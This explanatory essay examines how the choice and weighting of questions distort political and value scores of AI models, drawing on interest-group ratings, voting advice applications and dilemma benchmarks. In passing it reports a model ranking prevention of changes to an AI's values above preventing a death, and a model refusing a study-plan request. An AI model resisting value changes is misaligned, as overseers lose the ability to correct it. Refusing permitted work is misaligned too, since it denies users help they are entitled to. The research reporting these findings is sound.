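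Evaluators who suspect that a topic is missing can also write questions on it and see whether the score changes. People who study Congress can't fill gaps this way, and this is the most important difference from legislatures. *Political Bias Audits* put 1,643 items to six models in its first stage alone. All but 87 of them came from a single source of American survey questions, though, and ten times as many items chosen by the same rule would have the same expected bias.

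In Clinton's simulation, selection distorted estimates most when members voted almost without error. With no error at all, votes show only the order of members, not the distances between them. Some models come close to answering without error. Aldahoul and colleagues set the temperature to zero and found a median agreement between repeated answers above 0.95, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

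Some other models answer far less consistently. Du, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models*, put each question to four small models ten times. On a 40-item values questionnaire with a six-point scale, Mistral-7B never changed its answer, while GLM4-9B changed its answer at least once on every question. Yet GLM4-9B never changed its answer on 1,613 dilemmas with two options, so consistency depends on the question format as well as the model.

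Rewording the prompt is one way to add variation to a model's answers. When Aldahoul and colleagues reworded the instruction for a set of survey questions, agreement with the original answers averaged about 0.7 across 33 models. This variation could serve the same purpose as legislators' mistakes if a model changes its answer more often on items close to its own position. In the earlier example, the legislators at 0.1 and 0.3 would vote no on the same proposal 21% and 5% of the time. A legislator usually gets only one vote on a proposal, but if these two were models, about 33 independent rewordings of the question would make the difference between their rates of answering no twice its standard error.

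But an AI model's answers can change for reasons unrelated to its values. When Du and colleagues swapped the contents of the two options, Llama-3-8B's choices matched its original ones only about a third of the time, because it tended to pick whichever option came second. Such variation cannot help estimate the model's values. Variation that does reflect those values helps only if the analyst fits a statistical model of how answers depend on them, rather than just adding up points.

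Models from different companies are less independent than their number suggests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 among people.

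A formula for the effective number of respondents shows what such correlations cost:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

k is the number of respondents and r the average correlation between their errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.391 among nine models used as judges, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent ones. If chatbots' deviations on political items were equally correlated, the 24 that Rozado tested would be worth about 2.4.

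These studies used questions with right answers, so they are only indirect evidence about values. There is also some political evidence. Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, measured the probability that ten models assigned to texts by different parties. The models consistently assigned lower probability to texts by far-right and nationalist parties than to texts by social democrats. This pattern was already present after pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, and later tuning hardly changed it.

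Aldahoul and colleagues used survey answers and came to a different conclusion. Three models mostly answered near the political centre after pretraining, but after tuning their answers were close to those of strong Democrats. The two studies measured different things, so both may be right. Either way, models from different developers moved together. A left-of-centre result for two dozen chatbots on one test is therefore much weaker confirmation than the same result from two dozen unrelated respondents. Nearly identical models are also of little use for estimating an item's cutpoint, which requires respondents on both sides of it.

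### Is there a single position to estimate?

The argument so far rests on the assumption that a model has a position, which a test can measure wrongly. Aldahoul and colleagues reject this assumption. They write that a model "does not have a single latent ideology" but rather a family of response patterns that depend on its role, its instructions and other conditions.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, provide the most direct test. They had five models choose between pairs of options, either with no further context or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. They did not ask the models to play a different character. In one experiment the models compared 15 countries on traits such as having "better vibes" or being more democratic. For Llama-3.3-70B, the model on which they compared all three kinds of change, the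 share of comparisons with a significant difference was:

| What changed | Significant differences |
|---|---|
| Writing task | 37% |
| Paraphrase of the question | 10% |
| Temperature | 5% |

In a second experiment, the models chose between 50 outcomes, including deaths averted, sums of money and an AI avoiding shutdown. The broad order of the outcomes stayed similar, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but their relative values changed. For the median pair of outcomes, the ratio between their estimated values was 2.47 times as large in one context as in another. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing a single death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing the video script and for none in the other contexts.

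Removing the task does not provide a neutral baseline either. On subjective traits, all five models favoured richer countries more with no task than they did on average across contexts. Questionnaires are usually sent without context, so they sample only one of the many conditions in which a model might answer.

The best reply is that a model's values may be a distribution with a stable centre. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) sent 150,000 queries across 625 scenarios to each of 106 models and mapped the answers onto ten value dimensions. Each model's individual answers varied but clustered together, and for about half of 21 representative models the cluster was tighter than the spread of values within any national group of people.

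This evidence is weaker than the sample size suggests. It compares the spread between different people with the spread between one model's own answers. Part of the evidence for a stable centre also comes from an emoji-prediction task, which has right answers and reveals little about values. And any respondent's answers to 625 scenarios have an average that depends on which scenarios were chosen, so the agenda effect remains even if the answers cluster tightly.

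There is better support for the more modest claim that a model's answers can be stable within a context and change predictably between contexts. In *PTCBENCH* (2026), models gave nearly the same personality scores on repeated tests under neutral conditions, but their scores shifted by different amounts when the prompt placed them in different locations. Trhlik and colleagues also found shifts in consistent directions. For someone who uses a model to write news articles, how it tends to respond in that context matters whether or not it has a deeper position.

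Aldahoul and colleagues argue that such patterns are worth measuring because they could influence users. Their own experiment gives limited support for this claim. Talking with a model changed people's attitudes when the researchers had told it to argue for one side, but the researchers detected no effect when it conversed normally.

### What "bias" means without a true position

Aldahoul and colleagues also object to the term "political bias". They argue that a bias is a departure from the truth and that political neutrality has no agreed definition. The agenda effect doesn't depend on a definition of neutrality. Once researchers define a population of questions and contexts and decide how much weight each should have, the model's average answer over that population is a definite number, even if nothing inside the model corresponds to it. A test is biased if its expected score differs from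 that number. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) similarly treats the three prompt types in its study as a sample from a broader universe of prompting strategies.

The drawback is that the "true value" depends on the chosen population of questions, so two accurate scores for the same model can differ.

### Ranking, locating and predicting

The importance of question selection depends on how the score is used. When models are ranked on the same items, any effect an item has on all of them equally (ν_i) cancels out. A questionnaire that shifts every model two points to the left leaves their order intact. The order is wrong only if the choice of items affects models differently. For example, if one model is unusually conservative on policing, a questionnaire that omits policing makes it look too liberal compared with the others. The order can also depend on context. Trhlik and colleagues had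 nine models write texts on 100 topics and scored the emotions and personality traits in them. The models' rankings changed between contexts, although the differences between models were so small that the changes meant little.

Locating a model on a political scale is harder. As *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) explains, researchers usually either apply an answer key or compare the model with human data. With an answer key, any tendency the items share to push answers in one direction shifts the score directly. With human data, this effect cancels only if the items push people and models equally. The result also depends on which people are used for comparison. The models that Aldahoul and colleagues tested were mostly moderate next to Supreme Court justices but more liberal than most voters. Human answers also exist only for questions that people have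 already been asked, so a comparison with members of Congress depends on which issues came to a roll-call vote.

Predicting conduct is the most demanding use of a question set, because the items must resemble situations that may not look like questions. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models how often they would do things such as give in to pushback or lie under pressure, then compared the answers with the models' measured behaviour across different conditions. The average correlation was 0.04. Showing a model the exact test items raised the correlation to only 0.24, while the average behaviour of other models had a correlation of 0.53 with the model's own.

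Measuring behaviour instead of asking questions did not solve the problem. Blandfort and Pawar generated new scenarios from descriptions of the original ones and measured the same behaviours in the same models. Behaviour in the new scenarios predicted behaviour in the originals at only 0.14 on average, though the figure was 0.56 for a test of harmful conduct by models acting as agents.

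## Which issues are asked about

A test-maker chooses which issues to ask about (coverage) and what share of the questions each issue gets (weight). These choices can change a model's score even if every question is fair and the model answers each one the same way every time.

### A total score is a weighted average

Suppose that a model gives the left-wing answer to a share m_k of the items on issue k, and that issue k has a weight of w_k. With K issues, its share of left-wing answers over the whole question set is

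total = w_1 m_1 + w_2 m_2 + … + w_K m_K

The weights add up to 1. The m's depend on the model, but the test-maker sets the w's.

Take a model that gives the left-wing answer on 80% of economic items and 40% of social items:

| Share of items that are economic | Left-wing answers overall |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 60% |
| 1 in 4 | 50% |
| 1 in 5 | 48% |

The model scores clearly left of the midpoint with an even mix of social and economic items, but slightly right of it when only one item in five is economic, even though its answers are the same. Each time the test-maker shifts a tenth of the items from social to economic issues, the total rises by 4 points, a tenth of the 40-point gap between the two topics. The mix would make no difference if the model answered both topics alike, so it matters most for models whose views vary by issue, such as Mistral Large, which gives conservative answers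 on policing.

Reporting economic and social scores separately removes this problem, but each is still an average over narrower issues. A "social" score might combine abortion, prisons, religion and immigration, and its value depends on how many items cover each issue. Some tests also give certain items more weight than others. Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, a voting advice application, for example, lets users give double weight to the statements they care about.

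No set of weights is neutral, because the right weights depend on the population of questions that the test is meant to represent. *The content and formulation of statements in Voting Advice Applications*, by Van Camp, Lefevere and Walgrave, compares the published guidelines of application builders with the applications they built. The makers of Belgium's Doe De Stemtest ("Do the Vote Test") want more statements on important issues, while several other builders stress breadth.

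In practice, the applications spread their statements over many issues. Van Camp's team sorted 954 statements from 26 applications in nine countries into 18 issues and measured how concentrated they were, on an index from 0 (equal shares for many issues) to 1 (every statement on the same issue). The applications scored between 0.01 and 0.06. The most common issue, government finances, taxes and budgets, accounted for only 10% of the statements. Van Camp and colleagues point out that a wide spread can give minor issues a lot of attention, even though it looks fair. If every issue had an equal share of the statements, one that few voters think about would affect the score as much as the one that decides the election.

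### Half a million versions of one questionnaire

The clearest direct test of question selection used human respondents. For the Belgian general election of June 2007, political scientists from four universities wrote 50 statements for the voting aid application Doe De Stemtest, balanced them by issue and political direction, and had the parties answer them. The final application used 36 of the statements. In *Voting Aid Applications and the Effect of Statement Selection*, Walgrave, Nuytemans and Pepermans (2009) examined what results a different set of 36 would have produced.

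They had answers to all 50 statements from 1,000 randomly sampled Dutch-speaking Belgians. There are 937 billion ways to choose 36 statements from 50, so they drew 500,000 of these lists at random. For each list, they compared every respondent with every party and counted the closest party as the application's advice. The respondents, their answers and the parties' positions stayed the same throughout.

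The Christian Democrats' share of the advice ranged from 5% to 32%, depending on the list. The far-right Vlaams Belang ranged from 4% to 26%, and the Liberals from 0.3% to 23%. These are the averages, with the parties' real results for comparison (three of the parties ran jointly with a smaller partner):

| Party | Average share of advice | Standard deviation between lists | Share of the vote, 2007 |
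|---|---|---|---|
| Socialists | 39.2% | 7.2 | 16.3% |
| Christian Democrats | 16.0% | 4.1 | 29.6% |
| Vlaams Belang | 12.5% | 3.6 | 19.0% |
| Liberals | 6.8% | 3.9 | 18.8% |
| Greens | 3.8% | 2.5 | 6.3% |

The widest ranges come from the most unusual of half a million lists, so the standard deviations are a better guide to what a test-maker should expect. With about two-thirds of the lists, the Christian Democrats received between 12% and 20% of the advice. That is still a large difference for lists drawn from the same carefully chosen shortlist.

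The Socialists gained the most, with voters advised to choose them more than twice as often as people voted for them, and the Christian Democrats and Liberals lost the most. People also vote out of habit, party loyalty or tactics, so the gap between advice and votes doesn't prove that the statements were biased. But Walgrave, Nuytemans and Pepermans conclude that a set of statements has a built-in tendency to favour certain parties, and that another set could favour different ones.

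The simulation probably understates how much selection matters, because any two lists of 36 statements drawn from the same 50 share at least 22. Sampling theory implies that a simple average would vary about 1.9 times as much if each list were drawn from a very large pool instead. This is only a rough indication, because shares of advice are not simple averages.

Giving important issues more weight made the results vary more. In a second round, the researchers weighted each statement by how much of a party's manifesto dealt with that issue. The average standard deviation rose from 4.3 to 5.5, and the Liberals' more than doubled, to 8.4. When a few statements carry much of the weight for a party, its result depends heavily on whether those statements are included.

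Real applications disagree in the same way. Walgrave and colleagues cite a study that compared the advice two Dutch applications, Stemwijzer and Kieskompas, gave the same sample of citizens in the 2006 election. Stemwijzer advised 28% of them to vote for the left-wing Socialist Party, while Kieskompas advised only 12% to do so. Of the people who used both, 43% got identical advice. The two applications may also have calculated their matches differently, so the choice of statements may not explain the whole gap.

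The choice of statements has some predictable effects. In *A perfect match?*, Lefevere and Walgrave (2014) analysed the Belgian application again and found that including more statements on the classic left-right divide sent more left-wing voters to left-wing parties and more right-wing voters to right-wing ones. It also favoured parties with extreme positions on that divide. Parties did worse when the list had more statements on salient issues.

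The simulation counted only each voter's closest party, and a small change in the statements can change which party that is. A percentage match between an AI model and one party should therefore vary less with the choice of statements than the advice did.

### Placing AI models with the Wahl-O-Mat

Researchers now use voting advice applications, especially the Wahl-O-Mat, to estimate AI models' political positions. Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education publishes a new version of the Wahl-O-Mat before each major election. A team that includes young voters, political scientists and statisticians writes its statements, and the parties supply their own answers. The agency's guidelines favour the election's most important issues, topics of particular interest to young people, and statements on which the parties differ.

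Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, gave the 38 statements for the 2025 federal election to seven openly available models, including versions of Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek. A model could answer yes, neutral or no. It got full credit for matching a party's answer, half credit if only one of the two was neutral, and none for the opposite answer. When asked in German, the models had an average match of 68% with the Left Party, 67% each with the Greens and the centre-left SPD, 47% with the centre-right CDU/CSU and 39% with the far-right AfD.

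By a rough count, eight of the 38 statements are about energy, climate, transport or farming, four about immigration, asylum or citizenship, two about policing or criminal law, and one about abortion, so the first group had twice the weight of immigration. Someone who thinks immigration mattered more in that election would want a different mix of statements, which might produce different matches.

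Other studies found the same broad order. *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* (Dormuth, Franke and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models and found average matches of 79% with the Greens and 28% with the AfD. *Political Bias in Large Language Models* (Kurtulus and Kruspe) ran each statement 100 times and counted only identical answers. In German, ChatGPT gave the same answer as the Greens on 84% of the statements and as the AfD on 26%.

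The result holds for several models, prompts and scoring rules, but all three studies used the same 38 statements, so they can't show that it would hold for other questions. *GermanPartiesQA* (2024) is more useful for that purpose because it used Wahl-O-Mat statements from before the 2025 list. GPT-4 matched the Greens on 74% of those statements, the SPD on 70%, the CDU/CSU on 50% and the AfD on 37%.

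An even closer comparison is possible because some of the models are fixed files that anyone can download. A year before the federal election, Rettenberger, Reischl and Schutera (2024), in *Assessing Political Bias in Large Language Models*, had given Llama 3 70B the 38 Wahl-O-Mat statements for the European election. These are its matches in German on the two lists:

| Party | European election, 2024 | Federal election, 2025 |
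|---|---|---|
| Greens | 88.2% | 73.7% |
| Left Party | 78.9% | 77.6% |
| AfD | 21.1% | 26.3% |

The match with the Greens fell by 14.5 points, equivalent to five and a half of the 38 statements. The Greens went from far ahead of the Left Party in 2024 to behind it in 2025. The model's best match in 2025 was Die PARTEI, a satirical party. Besides the statements, the prompts also changed, and parties may have revised their positions. But the pattern fits the Belgian simulation. The AfD stayed far behind on both lists, while the ranking near the top depended on the list.

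### Do different questionnaires agree?

Another way to check for an agenda effect is to give the same models several questionnaires. Sakhawat and colleagues used the 62-item Political Compass, the 46-item SapplyValues and the 70-item 8Values, and found that how closely the results agreed depended on the topic. Across 26 models, economic scores from the Political Compass correlated strongly with those from 8Values (0.92) and SapplyValues (0.91).

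The social scales did not agree. The Political Compass social axis tracked cultural progressivism rather than attitudes to authority. The study reports the size of this correlation with progressivism as 0.64 before aligning the direction of the scales and 0.72 afterwards, so its exact strength is uncertain. The axis probably tracks progressivism because it includes statements on sex, religion and personal values. Models that differ on those topics will get different scores even if they have the same view of state power.

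*The Political Preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024), the study of 24 chatbots mentioned at the start, provides some independent support for this reading. One of its tests, the Political Spectrum Quiz, has separate scales for culture-war issues and authority. The models were clearly liberal on culture, with an average of −3.19, but had no statistically significant lean on authority. On the Political Compass, which has only one social scale, the same models scored as strongly libertarian, at −4.19.

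The questionnaires can even give opposite results about how one model has changed. Sakhawat's team compared two Llama 3 models before and after instruction tuning, the training that makes a model follow requests. Both models moved left on economics on all three questionnaires. On social issues, the tuned 70B model was 1.6 points less libertarian on the Political Compass but 5.9 points more progressive on SapplyValues. Two pairs of models are not much evidence, and untuned models often answer questionnaires poorly. Still, a researcher who used only one of these tests would have had no reason to suspect that another would give the opposite result.

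The common claim that models lean the same way on nearly every test conflicts with these disagreements. It rests mainly on Rozado's study, which gave 24 chatbots 11 tests each and repeated every test ten times. On most tests, most models scored left of centre. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* cites this result to justify using only the Political Compass.

The main exception was the Nolan Test, on which most of the models came out as centrists. Like the World's Smallest Political Quiz, another test in the study, it has one scale for economic issues and one for personal issues, each with a midpoint of 50. On the quiz, the models averaged 33 for economic issues and 71 for personal issues, which put most of them in its "progressive" region. On the Nolan Test, the economic average could not be distinguished from the midpoint, and the personal average was 57. The models were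 the same and the scales had similar names, so the difference must come from the items, the answer options or the scoring.

Ten tests against one looks like a convincing majority, but the tests are not independent witnesses. Rozado chose most of them by their rank in Google's search results. Popular tests may well share a view of which issues matter and which answers count as left-wing. One can write a model's score on test t as

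score_t = true position + c + e_t

where c is a shift that all the tests share because of similar content, and e_t is the part peculiar to test t. Averaging over many tests shrinks the contribution of the e's but leaves c untouched. If c were two points to the left, a perfectly centrist model would look left-wing on almost every test. Rozado's later *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) averages three two-axis tests into one economic and one social score, which makes the results more stable without removing any shift that the three have in common.

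A high correlation between two scales shows only that models keep roughly the same relative positions on both. Two economic scales could correlate at 0.92 even if one put every model on the left and the other put them all around the centre.

Tests with different origins are more persuasive. The Wahl-O-Mat compares models with the stated positions of real parties, and the studies of parliamentary motions use proposals that politicians wrote for their own purposes. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) cites a benchmark of 2,500 political statements from the company Promptfoo, on which every leading model scored left of centre. A quirk of one short questionnaire probably can't explain all of these results. The simplest explanation is that the models generally lean left, at least on economic issues and by the standards of Western party politics. The size of the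 lean and its meaning on social issues are much less certain.

### What the midpoint stands for

When a test has an answer key, its designers choose the midpoint, as the Political Compass formulas showed, and the items' cutpoints determine what that midpoint means politically. Someone slightly left of centre might agree that the state should own the railways but disagree that it should own every large company. A questionnaire full of statements like the second would place this person on the right. Including equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing statements solves this problem only if the two sets are equally demanding.

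Researchers can use parties to define the centre instead, but the result then depends on which parties they choose. Exler's team spaced the five main parties in the Bundestag, the German parliament, evenly in seating order: the Left Party at −1, the SPD at −0.5, the Greens at 0, the CDU/CSU at 0.5 and the AfD at 1. A model's score was the average of these positions, weighted by its match with each party. A model that agreed only with the Greens would therefore score 0, the exact centre, even though the team describes them as centre-left in the same study.

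The midpoint of this scale also gives small and large parties equal weight. A model that matched all five parties equally well would score zero, however many votes each had received. Exler and colleagues calculated that the newly elected Bundestag was well to the right of zero. They acknowledge that a model's score can change when the parliament does, without any change in the model.

An electorate's average score may not be at the midpoint of a test either. In the Belgian simulation, the average list of questions matched 39% of voters with the Socialists. A model matched with the Socialists would have the same result as a large share of the Flemish public, so that result alone wouldn't show that the model is unusually left-wing. Testing that would require giving voters the same questions and comparing their scores with the model's.

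Even that comparison depends on the weights. Suppose the voters in some country give the left-wing answer on 60% of economic items and 50% of social items, and compare them with the model from the earlier example:

| Share of items that are economic | Model | Voters | Model compared with voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 60% | 55% | 5 points to the left |
| 1 in 5 | 48% | 52% | 4 points to the right |

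The model is to the left of these voters on economics and to the right of them on social issues, so whether it appears to their left or right overall depends on the share of questions about each.

Very different patterns of answers can also produce a score near the centre. In Exler's study, Mistral 7B answered "neutral" to all but three of the English statements. A respondent who is neutral on everything gets a 50% match with any party that takes a side on everything, so Mistral's matches with all 12 parties fell between 51% and 59%. This put it about 2% left of centre on the left-right scale. In a 2025 study, Rozado found that untuned models scored near the centre on political questionnaires but slightly to the left on three other kinds of test, and suggested that incoherent answers to the questionnaires might explain the difference.

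Strong left-wing and right-wing views can also average out to a score in the middle. Walgrave, van Erkel and colleagues report in *How Issue Salience Pushes Voters to the Left or to the Right* that a considerable share of Belgian voters are left-wing on economic issues and right-wing on cultural ones, or the reverse. Western European parties tend to take similar positions on both kinds of issue, so no party fits these voters. A model with the same mix of views could score at the midpoint of a questionnaire and still disagree with centrist parties on most of its issues.

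## Questions chosen because they divide

Once a test-maker has decided which issues to cover, the obvious questions to pick are ones that divide respondents, because a question that everyone answers the same way doesn't help distinguish between them. American interest groups have long rated members of Congress using votes that divide them. Every year, groups such as the liberal Americans for Democratic Action and the American Conservative Union pick about 20 votes and publish the percentage on which each member took the group's side. The ratings put members in a sensible order but exaggerate how far apart the most liberal and most conservative members are.

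### Artificial extremism

The political scientist James Snyder named this problem in a 1992 article, *Artificial Extremism in Interest Group Ratings*. Interest groups rarely score lopsided votes, so Snyder argued that their ratings "will exaggerate the degree of extremism in the distribution of legislators' ideal points" (quoted in Brunell, Koetzle and colleagues, *The R² = .93*, 1999). A lopsided vote divides legislators at a point near one end of the scale, so without such votes the ratings can't separate the members there.

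Suppose that members are spread evenly from 0 on the left to 1 on the right, and that they vote without error. A conservative group scores only votes with cutpoints between 0.4 and 0.6. Everyone to the left of 0.4 opposes the group every time and scores 0, and everyone to the right of 0.6 scores 100. That puts 40% of members at each extreme. If the cutpoints are evenly spaced, the other 20% fill the range in between. The last column shows the ratings that the same members would get from votes with cutpoints along the whole scale:

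| Member's position | Cutpoints from 0.4 to 0.6 | Cutpoints from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.35 | 0 | 35 |
| 0.45 | 25 | 45 |
| 0.55 | 75 | 55 |
| 0.65 | 100 | 65 |
| 0.95 | 100 | 95 |

The members at 0.05 and 0.35 get the same rating, while those at 0.45 and 0.55, who are much closer together, are rated 50 points apart. The left half of the chamber averages 5 and the right half 95, instead of 25 and 75. The ratings therefore suggest two opposing camps, although the chamber has none. They still correlate with members' true positions at 0.92.

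Kisaalita (2020), in *Pick Your Poison*, gives an example from the US Senate. In 2017 three Democrats, Joe Manchin, Heidi Heitkamp and Joe Donnelly, voted with the Republicans on three of the four roll calls that put Neil Gorsuch on the Supreme Court. The American Conservative Union scored only the other one, a party-line vote. In its 2017 ratings, Heitkamp and Donnelly got 0%, Manchin got 8%, and the lowest-rated Republican, Susan Collins, got 48%. Poole and Rosenthal's method, which uses the full voting record, also made Manchin the most conservative Democrat and Collins the most liberal Republican, but it put them only 0.053 apart on a scale from −1 to 1.

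Kisaalita drew hundreds of random samples of 25 or 100 votes from the modern record. The positions estimated from these samples were consistent with those from the full record, so the small number of votes was not the cause.

Groups also tend to choose votes that separate their own allies. In the example, a left-wing group might score votes with cutpoints between 0.1 and 0.5. Everyone to the right of 0.5 would score 0, while the group's allies would spread out over the whole range. Brunell and colleagues found this pattern in the ADA's ratings of the House from 1971 to 1996. Republicans averaged 16.7 with a standard deviation of 18.7, and Democrats averaged 63.8 with a standard deviation of 28.1. The evidence for the ACU is weaker, since its ratings of Republicans varied slightly less than its ratings of Democrats. Still, the two groups often disagreed about who was extreme. The ACU gave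 a House member 0, its most liberal rating, 1,031 times, but the ADA gave the same member a perfect 100 in only 18.5% of those cases. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of −0.92, so a researcher who checked only the correlation might have thought them interchangeable.

### "The most liberal senator"

In February 2004 the magazine *National Journal* rated John Kerry, soon to be the Democratic presidential candidate, the most liberal senator of 2003. According to PolitiFact, its editors and reporters base the ratings on votes they think divide liberals from conservatives. They chose 62 votes for 2003, and Kerry missed 37 of them while campaigning. Republicans made the label a catchphrase, but by August the magazine was calling it misleading (UPI, 2004).

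Clinton, Jackman and Rivers (2004), in *"The Most Liberal Senator"?*, reanalysed the votes with their item response model. They could not distinguish Kerry's record on the 25 votes he cast from the records of two other Democrats, Paul Sarbanes and Jack Reed, and they put the chance that he was the most liberal senator at roughly one in three. When they used 498 votes from the previous Congress, nearly all of which Kerry had attended, their best estimate was that he ranked 16th, and almost certainly between 10th and 20th.

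Missed votes were the main problem here, so this is only partly a case of artificial extremism. But even a senator with perfect attendance who took the liberal side on every scored vote could be anywhere to the left of the leftmost cutpoint. Clinton and colleagues compare this to a student who gets every question right, which shows the examiner that the student is good but not how good. The same dispute came up four years later, when Roll Call's *Senate Vote Ratings Not All They're Cracked Up to Be* (2008) quoted a blogger's complaint that Barack Obama had been rated the most liberal senator with 65 liberal votes out of 66, ahead of Hillary Clinton with 77 out of 82.

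### Errors in later analyses

Researchers often use interest group ratings in regressions to explain something else, such as how loyal members are to their party. *Interest Group Ratings and Regression Inconsistency* (Herron, 2001) shows that these regressions are generally inconsistent, which means the estimates do not approach the true values however much data the researcher collects. If the regression includes both a rating and a party label, even the sign of the estimated effect of party is unreliable.

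The example from 0 to 1 can produce this error. Suppose an outcome depends only on members' true positions and rises one for one with them. Members to the right of 0.5 belong to the right-hand party and the rest to the left-hand party. A regression of the outcome on party and on the ratings (rescaled to run from 0 to 1) gives the right-hand party an effect of −0.19, although the true effect is zero. The ratings exaggerate the distance between the parties, and the false party effect offsets this exaggeration.

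Researchers disagree about the direction of the error when the rating is the only explanatory variable. Brunell and colleagues expected the estimated effect of ideology to be too small. When they used the ACU's ratings to correct the ADA's, the estimated effect on party loyalty rose by 11%. Herron finds that the estimate is too large, and that a second rating cannot fix it because the two ratings' errors are correlated. In the example, the estimate would be 0.57 instead of 1, but it would be above 1 if the cutpoints were spread more widely than the members. A better correction therefore requires knowing where the cutpoints are. Herron (2000) proposes one in *Cutpoint-Adjusted Interest Group Ratings*, and it improved the ratings in simulations.

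### AI tests built from disagreement

Some tests of AI models select items in much the same way. One audit kept the 500 survey items with the widest gap between Democrats and Republicans. In other tests, researchers write dilemmas that set two values against each other and may then keep the ones on which models disagree most.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, did both on a large scale. They started with 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had three AI models write user requests in which the two values conflict. In one request, a user asks for a paragraph assuring a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely cut IT costs by 50%, with no caveats. They also had the models write versions in which the user clearly favours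 one of the values, to make the choice harder. This produced more than 410,000 scenarios.

Twelve models from four companies responded to each scenario, and an automated grader scored how far each response favoured each of its two values, from 0 to 6. The researchers calculated the standard deviation of the 12 scores for each value and used the larger of the two as the scenario's disagreement. They kept scenarios with a disagreement of at least 1.5 and removed near-duplicates, which left 43,960.

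This filter favours even splits over cases where one model differs from the rest. If the models split six against six, a gap of 3 points is enough for a scenario to pass. If eleven models get the same score, the twelfth has to be 6 points away. Five of the models were from Anthropic and five from OpenAI, so the filter was more likely to select questions that divide the two companies' models than questions on which only one model differs.

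The study's main aim was to find flaws in the written rules that developers train models to follow. Three AI judges therefore checked whether five OpenAI models had kept to OpenAI's published rules. These are the shares of scenarios in which a majority of judges found a response non-compliant or unclear:

| Scenarios (1,000 of each) | At least one of the five models | All five models |
|---|---|---|
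| Random, from all those generated | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all 12 models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The models, the rules and the judges are the same in every row. Changing the selection of scenarios was enough to more than triple the share with at least one failure. (The judges agreed with one another only moderately, so the exact figures are uncertain.)

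Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built conflict into the dilemmas in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* when writing them, and did not filter them afterwards. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet expand each of 1,040 short questions about risky AI behaviour into ten detailed dilemmas, then took a random sample of 3,000. The sample represents the full set well, but every dilemma in that set puts values in conflict. A model chooses one of two actions, and its choice counts as a win for the values behind that action. Elo, a rating system borrowed from chess, turns the wins and losses into a ranking of 16 values.

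All the leading models ranked privacy first or second, but they differed more on care, meaning concern for others' welfare. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 ranked it in their top three, while GPT-4.1 ranked it 10th and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 11th.

The ranking of values changed substantially with the type of question. When Chiu and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet directly which of two values mattered more, both models ranked privacy 14th, but their choices in the dilemmas put it first. Chiu and colleagues interpret this as a gap between the models' stated preferences and their choices, but the selection of dilemmas could also contribute. Elo adjusts for which value was on the other side, but not for how much was at stake. If the dilemmas often set a serious breach of privacy against a modest benefit, privacy will often win, even for a model that would readily give it up when the stakes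 were more even. The difference between models on care is more trustworthy because they all faced the same dilemmas.

### The case for divisive items

Items that divide respondents are efficient. In the item response model, the information that an item gives about a respondent at position x is

I(x) = b² f(z)² / [F(z)(1 − F(z))], with z = bx − a

where b and a are again the item's discrimination and difficulty, and f is the slope of the cumulative normal curve F. When the respondent is equally likely to say yes or no, this comes to about 0.64b². When the respondent is 99% certain to say yes, it is only 0.07b². One well-placed item is therefore worth about nine on which the answer is nearly certain. For a researcher who wants to rank models and has to pay for every answer, that is a strong reason to drop questions on which they all agree.

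However, the formula depends on x, so an item that splits a panel of models evenly is informative mainly about the models in the middle. Ranking the models at either end requires items that most of the panel would answer alike, and a filter for disagreement tends to remove those items. Adaptive tests in education solve this problem by choosing harder or easier questions based on a student's earlier answers.

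Selected items are also good for finding faults, because one example proves that a fault exists, whether or not the sample is random. Zhang and colleagues found scenarios in which OpenAI's rules required a model both to assume good intentions and to avoid helping with possible harm, so helping and refusing each broke a rule. They also found that Claude 4 Opus had refused to give a user a study plan for synthetic biology. All five OpenAI models failed the check in 9.7% of the scenarios where they disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of those where they disagreed little, so a team looking for faults in the rules would waste much of its time on a random sample.

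There is some evidence that ranking models by their answers to dilemmas predicts their behaviour elsewhere. Chiu and colleagues compared 28 models' value ratings with their scores on HarmBench, which tests whether models go along with harmful requests. Models that prioritised privacy more tended to be safer (a rank correlation of 0.51), while those that prioritised care more tended to be less safe (−0.48). Six of the 16 values had statistically significant correlations, and chance alone would produce about one. Many of the models came from the same few families, so there were fewer than 28 independent cases. Still, rank correlations use only the order of the models, which is what divisive items measure best.

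### Why they don't measure distance in ordinary use

Keeping only the questions on which models disagree can make chance differences look like real ones. Two identical models that answer certain questions as if by coin toss will disagree on about half of them. If a researcher keeps only those questions, the recorded answers will differ on every one. If the researcher asks them again, the models will disagree on only about half. A researcher therefore needs new answers to measure how much models differ on the selected questions.

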